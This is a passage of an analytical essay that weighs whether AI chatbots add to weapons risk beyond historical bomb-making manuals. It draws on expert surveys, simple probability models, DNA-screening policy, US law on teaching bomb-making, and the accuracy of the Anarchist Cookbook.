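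A model can also have abilities that the public can't use. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says that the company deliberately launched Fable 5, a model for general users, with almost all biology queries blocked. An attacker would learn little from a model that refuses the whole subject, however much it could explain. A weaker open-weight model whose refusals have been trained away may teach the attacker more.

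## The case that it depends on the weapon and the user

A chatbot may be little more than another manual for someone building a crude explosive, but much closer to a teacher for someone attempting work that normally takes years of training. People who take this middle view first ask what stops most attempts at a particular weapon, and then whether a chatbot helps overcome it.

Instructions for crude weapons were never scarce, as Powell's library research showed. If few readers built anything, something else must have stopped most of them, such as a lack of will, care or materials. One more source of instructions should then change little.

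In expert fields such as virology, the published literature is also large, but few people can use it. It normally takes years of training to recognise when a result looks wrong, or to know which of two methods suits the available equipment. More text helps little here too, but help with the expertise itself could make a large difference.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither a book nor a teacher can supply the material, and few organisations other than governments have the money and industrial plant to produce it.

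The main obstacle to an attack depends on the tools available and on the person. If a tool makes the hardest step easy, the next hardest step becomes the main obstacle. A novice lacks expertise, but a working virologist already has it and is stopped mostly by not wanting to commit an attack. Instructions for crude weapons were plentiful, but good ones may not have been, so a chatbot that corrected a beginner's mistakes could help even there.

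### An accelerator more than an equaliser

In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) examined nuclear, biological and chemical weapons separately. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation, published the report in January 2026, and a US defence agency funded the year-long study behind it. The project team interviewed specialists, held a forecasting workshop and ran a survey of about 150 questions. Most of the core questions on biological weapons received between 29 and 53 answers, and those on nuclear and chemical weapons received somewhat fewer.

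The experts broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". An attacker has to get through research, acquisition, production, weaponisation (turning the material into a usable weapon) and delivery. For biological weapons, the experts expected AI to help most with early research and much less with large-scale production or weaponisation. One reason is that models need relevant data, and little exists on weaponisation because it has so few civilian uses. Across all three kinds of weapon, they thought the most immediate dangers were help with planning an operation and with spreading false information, neither of which makes a weapon easier to build.

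The obstacles differed by weapon, which broadly fits the middle view. AI might improve the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons but could not replace the uranium or plutonium. For chemical weapons, Bajema and Zarka list the remaining barriers as large quantities of starting chemicals, safe handling and practical skill. They add that existing methods work for many older agents, so an attacker has little reason to look for new ones.

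The user matters as much as the weapon. Public chatbots make mistakes, and a person needs to know the subject to notice them. Many of the experts said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

Bajema and Zarka give two accounts of who gains most. In one, states with money and expertise, which can build their own models from secret data, gain most. In the other, the main beneficiaries are people with partial expertise, such as scientists who don't know how to weaponise what they work on, or people with some background in chemistry. Both accounts can be true if states gain most from custom systems and people with partial expertise gain most from public chatbots.

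According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a research review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in the field probably gain speed and help with troubleshooting more than new abilities. States may improve less in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter more when a state already has specialists and laboratories to use it.

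Much of Bajema and Zarka's report is about intent, which they think other analysts neglect. The experts they interviewed complained that risk analysts overestimate attackers' originality, since most attackers have historically stayed with methods they know. Attackers can also choose guns and bombs, which are easier to get and control than biological and chemical weapons. Information about biological harm has become more accessible over the past three decades, yet few groups outside governments have moved from interest to action.

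All this is expert opinion, mostly from the United States and allied countries, and the team collected it before the current generation of models. Bajema and Zarka assert that AI cannot "teach" practical expertise, which people who compare chatbots to teachers dispute. But they also allow that AI can put experts' insights into words and suggest fixes for a failed procedure, and they expect the need for tacit knowledge to shrink if models come to match human knowledge in every field. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people with only a basic technical background, which suggests that the group able to benefit is already growing.

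### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Even if skilled people gain most from AI, unskilled people could still cause most of the danger because there are so many more of them. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple model of this trade-off between skill and numbers for biological risks in *Who Should We Fear More*. They treated a harmful event as the end of a chain of steps and gave each possible perpetrator a level of "power", roughly meaning skill and resources.

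The model has three main assumptions. Weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones, following a power law, the kind of distribution in which each step up in size is much rarer than the last. The chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. The steps are independent, so their probabilities multiply. If N people have a chance s of completing each step, and there are n steps, the expected number of successes is

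N × sⁿ.

Suppose 10,000 unskilled people each have a 10% chance of succeeding at every step, and 10 skilled people each have an 80% chance. These numbers are invented and far too high for any real weapon of mass destruction.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10,000 unskilled people | Expected successes, 10 skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.1 |
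| 6 | 0.01 | 2.6 |

Each extra step cuts the unskilled total by nine-tenths and the skilled total by a fifth. The unskilled total is therefore larger when the chain has two or three steps, and the skilled total is larger when it has four or more. Making a crude weapon is more like the short chain, and making a biological weapon is more like the long one.

Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern with their more realistic curves. If a biological event occurred, the expected perpetrator was a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly became the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps fell. When the steps were unequal, the hardest one limited people most. Montague (2023) argued in a reply that only well-resourced people acting deliberately could make an agent with very serious consequences.

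Suppose the six-step example also includes 100 people with partial training, who have a 50% chance at each step. Now suppose a chatbot raises everyone's chance at every step by ten percentage points.

| Group | Chance per step | Successes before | Successes after | Risk ratio | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unskilled | 10% → 20% | 0.01 | 0.64 | 64 | 0.63 |
| 100 partly trained | 50% → 60% | 1.56 | 4.67 | 3 | 3.10 |
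| 10 skilled | 80% → 90% | 2.62 | 5.31 | 2 | 2.69 |

The unskilled group has by far the largest risk ratio but contributes only about a tenth of the added successes. Most of the added danger comes from people who already knew something, as Bajema and Zarka's experts would expect. A trial that recruited only novices could therefore show a very large relative gain and still miss most of that danger.

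The result depends on the chatbot helping at every step. If one step remains nearly impossible, few people will succeed. Nuclear weapons are like this because the necessary material is so hard to get. If only one unskilled person in a million could get it, the 10,000 could expect no more than 0.01 successes in total, even if the chatbot made them certain to complete the other five steps.

Removing steps has a much larger effect than giving advice. If a new service let customers skip three of the six steps, the unskilled group's expected successes would rise from 0.01 to 10 without help from a chatbot. Sandberg and Nelson therefore recommend making sure that the steps are difficult enough and hard to bypass.

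The example leaves out differences in harm. A skilled group might well cause more deaths per success, which would further increase its share of the total harm. Nobody knows how many people in each row would actually try, and those numbers could change the ranking. If ten million unskilled people tried instead of ten thousand, they would account for nearly all the added successes.

### Why a mild record proves less for the worst weapons

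Underground manuals have had millions of readers. If very few of those readers built anything that worked, that is useful evidence about crude weapons, because there were enough cases for a meaningful average. There is no comparable set of cases for weapons that could kill millions of people.

*The Anarchist Cookbook* came out 55 years ago. Imagine that the chance of a catastrophic biological attack had been 1% in each of those years. The chance of getting through all of them without one would be

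0.99⁵⁵ ≈ 0.58,

so a clean record would still be the more likely outcome. If the chance had been one in ten thousand each year, a clean record would be almost certain. Fifty-five quiet years are therefore weak evidence for choosing between those two rates. But if such an attack would kill a million people, the higher rate means an average of 10,000 deaths a year and the lower one means 100. The quiet years do count against much higher rates, since at 5% a year the chance of seeing no attack would be only about 6%.

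Counting small attacks does little to help estimate the risk of a catastrophic one. Someone who studied every home-made bomb since 1971 would learn how often such bombs work, but almost nothing about the chance of a deliberate pandemic. Nearly all of those bombs were also made before attackers had chatbots.

People who agree that biological attacks have been rare disagree about why. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes past bioterrorism as "extremely rare and fortunately wimpy" and attributes this mostly to the limits of technology. The author thinks many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and so expects most future risk to come from non-state actors. Bajema and Zarka put much more weight on a lack of intent.

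Both explanations fit a history with few attacks, but they imply different outcomes as the technology gets easier to use. If Bajema and Zarka are right that information became easier to get over the past three decades while attacks remained rare, then information alone was probably not the main obstacle. That counts against the idea that another manual would be dangerous. It doesn't show what would happen if expertise also became easy to get, because the internet made papers and protocols easier to get but not experienced supervisors.

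The rare-event argument can also make a negligible risk look alarming, because anyone can multiply a million deaths by an invented probability, and the lack of past cases will never refute the result. The argument needs some other reason to think the chance isn't negligible. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tries to provide one by turning the results of AI capability tests into estimates of attack risk, using historical cases, expert judgement and the rates of comparable events. One of its main scenarios involves people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, who belong to the partly trained group in the example above. Estimates of this kind still rest on guesses, but critics can identify the specific guesses they disagree with.

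### Controls where plans meet materials

Governments can act before these disagreements are settled by controlling the point where a plan has to become a physical thing, as they have long done with uranium and plutonium. In biology, Chan and colleagues identify that point as DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, which turns a computer sequence into a molecule that can work in a living system. Checking orders for DNA uses Sandberg and Nelson's result about the hardest step, because making one unavoidable step very difficult can protect the public even while other steps get easier.

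In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a policy group that helped to organise it. The signatories want US legislators to require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to check requests for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate before shipping. They also want sellers to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check. Many of the largest sellers already do this voluntarily, and several of their executives signed the letter.

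The signatories did not need to agree about chatbots. They call the evidence on present dangers "genuinely mixed" and point out that scientists and governments recognised the case for screening decades ago. Sayash Kapoor signed, although he and his colleagues had suggested that access to information might not be a major barrier to biological attacks. Tristan Harris also signed. He had warned about Meta's model, and Mark Zuckerberg had tried to rebut the warning with a Google search. Christine Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, wrote that she signed partly because AI now gives many more people laboratory lessons that once took researchers years to learn.

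US rules still fall short of the requests in the letter. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and keep records. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close that gap, but neither had become law when NTI published its analysis on November 12.

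Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that a US law requiring screening could lead foreign suppliers to adopt it to keep their access to the American market, without waiting for a treaty. Hopkins also warns of deadlock in Congress and of the risk that the industry will gain too much influence over its regulators.

DNA screening has to keep improving, because AI can now design sequences that differ from the known dangerous ones. Chan and colleagues point out that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, so laboratories also need their own security against misuse by people who already have access to dangerous pathogens. DNA screening doesn't address crude explosives, where the nearest equivalent is checking who buys the ingredients.

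## How much harm the manuals did

Sceptics treat the manuals as an experiment that has already been run and caused little harm. Evidence of how much harm they did goes back to the 1880s, but most of it comes from prosecutors, police and politicians who were trying to convict someone or pass a law, not to measure how much the manuals added to the danger.

### From Chicago to *Inspire*

The anarchist Johann Most published *Science of Revolutionary Warfare* in German in 1885. The next year a bomb exploded at a labour rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago, and eight policemen and at least three civilians died. Prosecutors used Most's book against the anarchists they put on trial. According to Segal's (2015) review of Ann Larabee's history of weapons manuals (both are titled *The Wrong Hands*), they successfully argued that the book only had to have been near the defendants.

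Historians disagree about how much radicals used Powell's *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which appeared in February 1971. Anderson (2016), in *The History of Do-It-Yourself Weapons and Explosives Manuals in America*, gives it "an important instructional role" in the political violence of the 1960s and 1970s. The book came out too late to have taught anyone in the 1960s, however, and Anderson's short article names the Weather Underground as one of the groups involved but describes no particular attack. Larabee, an English professor who also wrote the Oxford University Press essay on Powell, says that investigators very rarely proved that the book had led to any crime.

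By the 1990s small publishers such as Paladin Press were selling manuals by mail, and dealers offered similar titles at gun shows. Then the texts moved online. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, which killed 168 people, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. A government investigator who visited a single website soon afterwards found more than 110 texts on making bombs.

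People also used online newsgroups to ask each other for help. In August 1996 one user asked for a formula and got a detailed one the next day. Another complained of nearly losing both arms while following a posted recipe, and was told it was their own fault. Newsgroups could already provide some of the help a teacher would, but not reliably.

Al-Qaeda's English-language magazine *Inspire* combined instructions with a call to attack. Its editor, Samir Khan, was an American citizen. A US drone strike in Yemen killed him and the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki in September 2011, but the magazine had already circulated online.

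According to Pacific Standard's *Shelf Help*, Larabee found that the information in underground manuals was almost always also available in newspapers, textbooks and government guides, where it was usually more accurate. One convicted bomber had consulted the *Cookbook* and similar books in a police academy library. While sponsoring a bill against online bomb recipes, then-Senator Joe Biden read a bomb recipe into the Congressional Record, which helped put that recipe online.

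### The Justice Department's study

Congress considered a ban on bomb-making instruction after the Oklahoma City bombing but first asked the attorney general to study the problem. The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) formed a committee of its own lawyers and officials from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF). Some members looked through libraries, catalogues and the internet. Criminal investigators searched their files for cases in which bombers had probably used published instructions, and the lawyers reviewed the law.

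The committee found that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily get them. The Library of Congress alone held at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject. The committee also found circumstantial evidence that criminals had relied on such material in a number of cases.

Its best-known figure comes from the ATF. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings found literature that suspects had taken from the internet, about three cases a year. The figure leaves out printed manuals, so it understates how many suspects owned instructions. It also includes cases whether or not the suspects had followed the texts. The committee did not say how many bombings the ATF had investigated in those years, so readers can't tell whether these cases were a large or small share.

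The FBI counted almost four times as many bombing incidents in 1994 as in 1984. The committee wrote that it had no data on what percentage of the increase, "if any", came from easier access to instructions. The FBI and the ATF still expected the texts to play "a significant role" in future attacks. That judgement came from experienced investigators, who see the readers who commit crimes but rarely see those who don't.

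The individual cases are more informative than the totals. The table shows some of those in the department's report.

| Case | Link to a text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Murder of a federal judge and a lawyer | Investigators found the *Cookbook* in the bomber's home | Two people died |
| World Trade Center bombing, 1993 | People connected with the attack had copies of American manuals | Six people died |
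| Anti-government group in Oklahoma, 1995 | Members followed a manual while building a bomb | The FBI arrested them before an attack |
| Tax protesters in Minnesota, from 1991 | Members learned to make a poison from a mail-order pamphlet | The FBI arrested them while they were considering targets |
| Two boys in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, 1996 | They followed instructions from the internet | Both suffered bad burns |

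In the two deadly cases, the report shows only that the attackers or their associates had manuals. In the cases where it shows that people followed a text, an arrest or an accident ended the project. This pattern supports the sceptics, but the table has too few cases to prove them right, and the report contains exceptions. One man who killed with a bomb had used a Marine Corps training manual. In another bombing case, which began in Topeka, Kansas, the suspect admitted working from a *Reader's Digest* article about the judge's murder. Neither text was an underground manual, which supports Larabee's point about ordinary sources. The two cases also show that published instructions, whatever their source, can help people who want to do harm.

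The department knew of nobody who had built a nuclear device from published information, but it knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set one off. In roughly half of them, the people making the threat had added sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers, which helped them sound as if they had a bomb.

### Owning a manual and using it

Larabee's judgement that only "a handful out of millions of readers" try the instructions, and "almost never effectively", seems to conflict with the department's report, which says that criminals frequently use such literature. Both can be right, because the investigators looked for the books among bombers, and bombers who used them could still be a tiny share of the readers Larabee describes.

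Suppose two million people read a manual and 20 of them carry out successful bombings, while another 20 bombers never saw it. Police would find the manual in half of their cases and might reasonably think it important, though only one reader in 100,000 would have become a bomber. We can't tell from either figure how many of the 20 needed the manual. If 18 would have found the same instructions in a library, the manual added two bombings.

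To judge whether a manual matters, investigators would also need to know how many people like the bombers owned one and never bombed anything, and nobody seems to have collected that number. Even if half of all bombers owned the *Cookbook*, that would mean little if half of their neighbours who were just as angry and interested in guns owned it too.

Larabee's main complaint is that police, courts and reporters often treat people who own the book as if they had used it. News stories have linked it to Timothy McVeigh, who bombed Oklahoma City, to the two Columbine school shooters, and to Jared Loughner, who shot the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords. She writes that these crimes "do not directly involve the book at all". According to Segal's account of her research, many owners only wanted to test the limits of free speech. Some defendants said they were too inept to make a weapon from the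 manuals they owned, but prosecutors gave this little weight.

This is a strong reason to give the lists of killers in stories about the *Cookbook* almost no weight when estimating the book's harm. It is weaker evidence that manuals in general were harmless. Larabee acknowledges that the *Cookbook* was very rarely proven to have led to crimes, but that it did happen, and the Oklahoma and Minnesota groups learned from other manuals.

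### The Boston Marathon bombing

The strongest counterexample, the Boston Marathon bombing, comes from Larabee's own essay. In April 2013 the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev killed three people and injured hundreds in the attack. Larabee writes that they used an article from the first issue of *Inspire*. Prosecutors presented writings by Khan and al-Awlaki at Dzhokhar's trial in 2015.

One successful attack is consistent with "almost never", but it shows that readers can turn a published text into a deadly attack, and that an average over millions of readers can hide a disaster. The brothers could probably have found equivalent instructions elsewhere, since there were plenty. That supports the claim that one more source adds little, but not that instructions as a whole make little difference.

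The case also shows why sales figures are a poor guide to how dangerous a manual is. Powell sold his book to anyone curious enough to buy it, while al-Qaeda wrote *Inspire* for people it hoped to recruit, so a larger share of the magazine's readers probably wanted to attack someone. As an invented example, a book with two million readers, one in a million of whom is willing to kill, reaches two potential attackers. A magazine with 10,000 readers, one in a thousand of whom is willing, reaches ten, and would be more dangerous even if its instructions were worse.

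### The people nobody counted

Nobody knows how many people read the manuals. Publishers counted copies sold, but people also borrowed, photocopied and downloaded the manuals, and many buyers probably read no more than the first few pages.

Failed attempts are harder still to count. Someone who buys materials, gets confused and gives up leaves no police file, and someone who causes a small explosion in a field may not either. Investigators learn about failures mainly when a person is hurt or arrested. They can also miss a manual's role in a successful bombing, since they may never find the manual if they don't catch the bomber.

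The comparison with chatbots depends heavily on the number of hidden failures. The table gives two invented histories that would look the same in a list of attacks.

| Invented figures | Few people tried | Many people tried |
|---|---|---|
| People who tried | 20 | 1,000 |
| Successful attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Success rate | 25% | 0.5% |
| Attacks if a better source raised the rate to 30% | 6 | 300 |

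In the first history, hardly anyone wanted to build a weapon, so better instruction would have helped few people. In the second, many people wanted to but failed. They may have lacked materials, nerve or skill, or followed bad instructions. If a lack of skill or bad instructions stopped most of them, a tool that corrected their mistakes could lead to a great many attacks. The number of attacks depends on the kind of help, though. A source that only doubled the success rate in each history would lead to ten attacks in both.

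Larabee's sentence gives some support to each column. Her "handful" suggests that interest was low, and "almost never effectively" suggests that those who did try mostly failed, which leaves room for help to make a difference. If both are accurate, a chatbot that fixed every failure would still add only a handful of attackers, unless its ease of use encouraged more people to try. People who cite the manuals' record to dismiss the danger from chatbots are therefore relying mainly on the claim that few people tried, which has the thinnest evidence.

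The recorded cases also involve crude weapons, mostly explosives. The Minnesota group's poison and the case of Thomas Lavy are exceptions. In 1993 Lavy tried to cross the Canadian border with a large quantity of a deadly poison, and investigators later found mail-order books on the subject in his cabin. He killed himself before his trial, so no court established what he had meant to do.

### A law about intent

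The United States responded to the manuals by punishing certain kinds of teaching and leaving most publication alone. Congress took four years to pass the ban. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed it in June 1995, and the Senate approved it, but negotiators from the two houses replaced it with the Justice Department's study and later removed it from two defence bills. It became law in August 1999 as part of a bill for the relief of a single company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

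Supporters wanted a new law because existing ones left gaps. Under the general federal law on aiding and abetting, prosecutors must show that someone committed the crime and that the helper wanted it to succeed. So a person who taught bomb-making in the hope of an attack could often escape prosecution if no attack followed.

The new provision, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. The official text, available from GovInfo, forbids anyone to teach or demonstrate how to make or use them, or to distribute information about this, in either of two situations:

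- The person intends the lesson or information to be used for a federal crime of violence.
- The person gives it to someone while knowing that this particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation. A bookseller who supplies a manual to strangers, without intending a crime or knowing that a customer plans one, breaks neither part of the law.

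The department thought that banning the manuals themselves would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has been unwilling to let the government suppress true information that is already public, because suppressing it achieves so little. Readers could still have found the same facts in encyclopaedias and government handbooks, which Congress was not going to ban. This reasoning is close to 1a3orn's substitution test for AI models.

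However, public availability is no defence for someone who deliberately helps a particular criminal. The department gave the example of a bank's blueprints, which a professor may show to architecture students. Someone who gives them to robbers to help with a robbery is an accomplice if it takes place, even if the blueprints came from a textbook or city hall. Courts have upheld convictions for running seminars on tax fraud and for instructing an individual drug maker. American law has thus long treated publishing a book differently from teaching someone whose plans the teacher knows.

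*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997) tested what happens when a publisher falls between the two. Paladin Press sold a book on contract killing to James Perry, who followed several of its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin agreed for the sake of argument that it had intended criminals to use the book, though it had known nothing of Perry's plans. A trial court ruled for the publisher in 1996, but a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, reversed that decision the next year. The judges wrote that the instructions were so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present". They also suggested that a publisher might still have protection if it merely foresaw, or even knew, that someone could misuse its information. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Paladin's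 insurer then chose not to risk a jury trial, and the publisher withdrew the book, according to IBPA, a publishers' association.

Perry's case is also some of the best evidence that a reader can follow a criminal manual closely and succeed. But his crime required guns and planning, not difficult technical work.

### Applying the rule to a chatbot

Section 842(p) is hard to apply to a chatbot because it depends on what a teacher intended or knew. A company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't want its users to bomb anyone, so the part about intent will rarely apply. The program itself is no easier to prosecute. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, and that rules based on intention might therefore leave nobody liable for the harm.

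The knowledge requirement is more interesting, because a user may tell a chatbot what the project is for, while no reader of the *Cookbook* could tell Powell. A human tutor who heard such a plan and kept teaching would probably be guilty. The company behind a chatbot counts as a "person" under the statute, but perhaps none of its employees has read the conversation. Prosecutors would have a much better case if the company's monitoring system flagged the conversation and staff read it and let the user continue.

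That could give companies a reason not to look. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley note in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that courts can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which might help where a company is aware of specific incidents connected with a crime. Developers of open-weight models are closer to the old publishers, since they can't see the conversations.

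Henderson and his co-authors considered a user who asks a chatbot for a manual on contract killing and then follows it, much as Perry did. They concluded that existing precedents would probably rule out liability "in all but the most extreme AI cases". A company would probably not be liable just because it knew in general that its model sometimes gives dangerous advice. They thought it might be liable if it paid people to train a model to help with every request and made no exception for crimes, but they expected such cases to be rare. A third party who deliberately retrained a model for criminal use would be easier to hold responsible, if prosecutors could prove that purpose.

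Florida is now testing how far these rules extend. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had aided or abetted the gunman in a university shooting (Fortune, 2026). "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in the statement *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged a crime, according to Newsday.

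In its legal defence, OpenAI makes the sceptics' argument that the information was already public. Under the department's reasoning about blueprints, public availability would not excuse a human accomplice who meant to help. The stronger part of the defence is that no human at the company meant to help. Uthmeier seems to see this difficulty. In September he called for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*).

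Ayres and Balkin want courts to ask whether the people who designed, trained and offered a chatbot took reasonable care to reduce foreseeable harm, much as courts do with a defective product, rather than ask what the chatbot intended. They argue that rules about intent exist largely to stop people from censoring themselves out of fear, which a program doesn't have. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person.

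A duty of care would fit chatbots better than a test of intent, because a developer can change how a model answers everyone, while a bookseller can only sell a book or refuse to. It could also make models less useful, because greater liability can lead companies to filter too aggressively, as Henderson and his co-authors warn. To decide what care is reasonable, a court would have to weigh the lost usefulness against the number of attacks a safeguard prevents, and the history of the manuals provides no reliable estimate of that number.

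## Whether wrong instructions make a text less dangerous

If most readers of the manuals failed because the instructions were wrong, a more accurate source could do much more harm. The accuracy of a 1971 handbook therefore matters to an argument about chatbots, but the public evidence is thin.

### Who attests the errors

Ken Shirriff's *Anarchist Cookbook FAQ*, a web page last updated in 2001, warned of "many dangerous errors" in the book, a judgement it attributed to unnamed "people who know explosives". Shirriff also checked one paragraph, which he chose himself, and found four obvious mistakes. In the parts based on an Army field manual, he found that Powell had simplified some of the material and apparently made some of it up. A man who had shared an apartment with Powell while Powell was writing the book told Shirriff that the contents were "garbage".

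Shirriff thought most of the files that circulated online under the same name were considerably worse. Powell had at least worked from real reference books, while many of the files seemed to come from their writers' imagination.

Some readers suspected that the CIA, the FBI or Powell himself had planted the mistakes to make the recipes fail or to injure would-be bombers. Shirriff found little evidence of this. Many of the mistakes were elementary and wouldn't have spoiled anything, so a saboteur would have had no reason to insert them. Larabee's essay for Oxford University Press suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the people who wrote popular manuals mostly wanted to show they could get away with publishing them and did not intend them for practical use. Writers with that aim have little reason to test their instructions.

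There is also evidence that the book was more accurate than its reputation suggests. According to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, much of its information about drugs was wrong, but a later FBI review judged the section on explosives "accurate in most respects". Shirriff wanted to keep people from blowing themselves up, so he had a reason to stress the errors. Investigators assessing a threat may have been inclined to stress what the book got right.

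If the FBI was right, errors are a smaller part of why the manuals have done little harm than their critics assume, and a lack of will, skill or materials is a larger part. That would support the sceptics' view that chatbots are harmless, whereas dismissing the *Cookbook* as junk weakens its value as evidence for that view.

### Failing and getting hurt

An error in instructions can make an attempt fail without injuring the reader or a bystander. It can also injure one of them even when the attempt succeeds. A cake recipe with too little flour spoils the cake and hurts nobody, while one that omits the warning to let the caramel cool may lead to the cook being burned even if the cake turns out well.

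Powell wrote that his chapter on explosives would "kill and maim more people than all the rest put together", according to a passage from Harper's that Longreads (2015) reprinted. He blamed readers who refused to take the subject seriously, not mistakes in the text. Shirriff wrote that children regularly blind, deafen, maim or kill themselves or their friends with home-made explosives. Neither of them counted the injuries or separated those caused by wrong instructions from those caused by carelessness. The two Massachusetts boys who were badly burned in 1996 were following instructions from the internet, but their burns don't show that the instructions were wrong, because a careless child can also be burned while following correct ones.

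Whether errors in dangerous instructions protect the public depends on who follows the instructions and how much harm an attack would do. In an invented example, 1,000 people try the instructions out of curiosity and 10 try them to attack someone. The errors raise everyone's chance of a serious injury from 1% to 3% and cut the attackers' chance of success from 20% to 10%, so they prevent one attack and cause about 20 extra injuries (2% of 1,010). The errors do more harm than good if the attack would have hurt five people, but far more good than harm if it would have killed thousands.

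Errors in instructions therefore seem most useful against the worst weapons. Contagious diseases complicate this, because an accident could infect people who were nowhere near it. A failed attempt could still cause some of the harm the attacker had planned.

### Twenty steps to a cake

The FBI and Shirriff may both have been right, because a text can be accurate in most respects and still fail most of its readers. Take a cake recipe with 20 steps, and suppose that each written step is right with probability 0.95. The chance that all of them are right is

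0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a cake recipe has 20 steps and any wrong step ruins the cake, a recipe whose steps are each 95% likely to be right will fail about 64% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99% reduces the failure rate to about 18%.

Now suppose the baker catches and repairs half of the errors before they do any damage. The chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 5% to 2.5%, so the recipe behaves as if each step were right with probability 0.975, and the chance of success rises to 60%. In general, if each step is right with probability *p*, the baker repairs a share *c* of the errors, and there are *n* steps, the chance of success is

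(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

Catching half of the errors in a 20-step recipe helps about as much as shortening the recipe to ten steps.

| Chance that each step is right | All 20 right | Success if the baker repairs half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 99% |

These figures assume that every uncorrected error is fatal and that errors at different steps are independent. The first assumption is too strict, since a little too much vanilla doesn't ruin a cake. If only one error in five is fatal, a recipe with 5% of its steps wrong has a fatal error in 1% of them and succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%.

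Errors also tend to cluster. An author who copied three chapters from a good source and invented the fourth will have most of the mistakes in one place. Suppose that three-quarters of the recipes in a book are perfect, and that each step in the remaining quarter has only an 80% chance of being right. Over the whole book, 95% of the steps are right, but about 75% of the recipes work, because all the errors are in the bad quarter. A reader who picks a recipe at random is therefore more likely to succeed than the simple calculation suggests, but one who needs a recipe from the bad quarter has almost no chance.

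A text's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much its errors protect people. It matters more which steps are wrong and whether the reader can discover the errors.

### Fixed mistakes and changing ones

A printed mistake is the same in every copy, and Powell told Shirriff that he had never revised the *Cookbook* after it first came out. A baker who trusts a recipe with a misprint that ruins it will fail every time, and may never suspect the book.

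Over time, though, other people may find the mistake and publicise it. Shirriff linked to several reviews that discussed the *Cookbook*'s errors, including one from an anarchist publisher. Reviews like these probably put many readers off, but they could also help a determined reader learn which parts not to trust.

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so a second attempt may not repeat the first one's mistakes. If each attempt at the cake had a fresh set of errors and a 36% chance of success, a baker would have a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The chance would stay at zero with the misprinted book. Real chatbots fall somewhere between these two cases, because a model that makes a mistake once is likely to make it again.

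A user can also ask a chatbot the same question again before acting. If the answers disagree, the user has a warning that a single printed page can't provide, but still doesn't know which answer is right. Asking a different chatbot may help more, unless both models learned the same mistake from the same public text.

Other features of chatbots make their errors harder to catch. A fluent wrong answer often comes in the middle of a conversation that has been useful so far. The *Cookbook*'s bad reputation gave readers some reason for caution, but nobody can compile a list of known mistakes for answers that a chatbot writes separately for each user. Errors can also build on one another. If a chatbot wrongly tells a baker that the oven runs too hot, its later advice on timing, shelf position and tin size may all rest on that mistake. Because the wrong steps are consistent with each other, the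 baker won't find the problem by checking one against another.

### How often leading models guess

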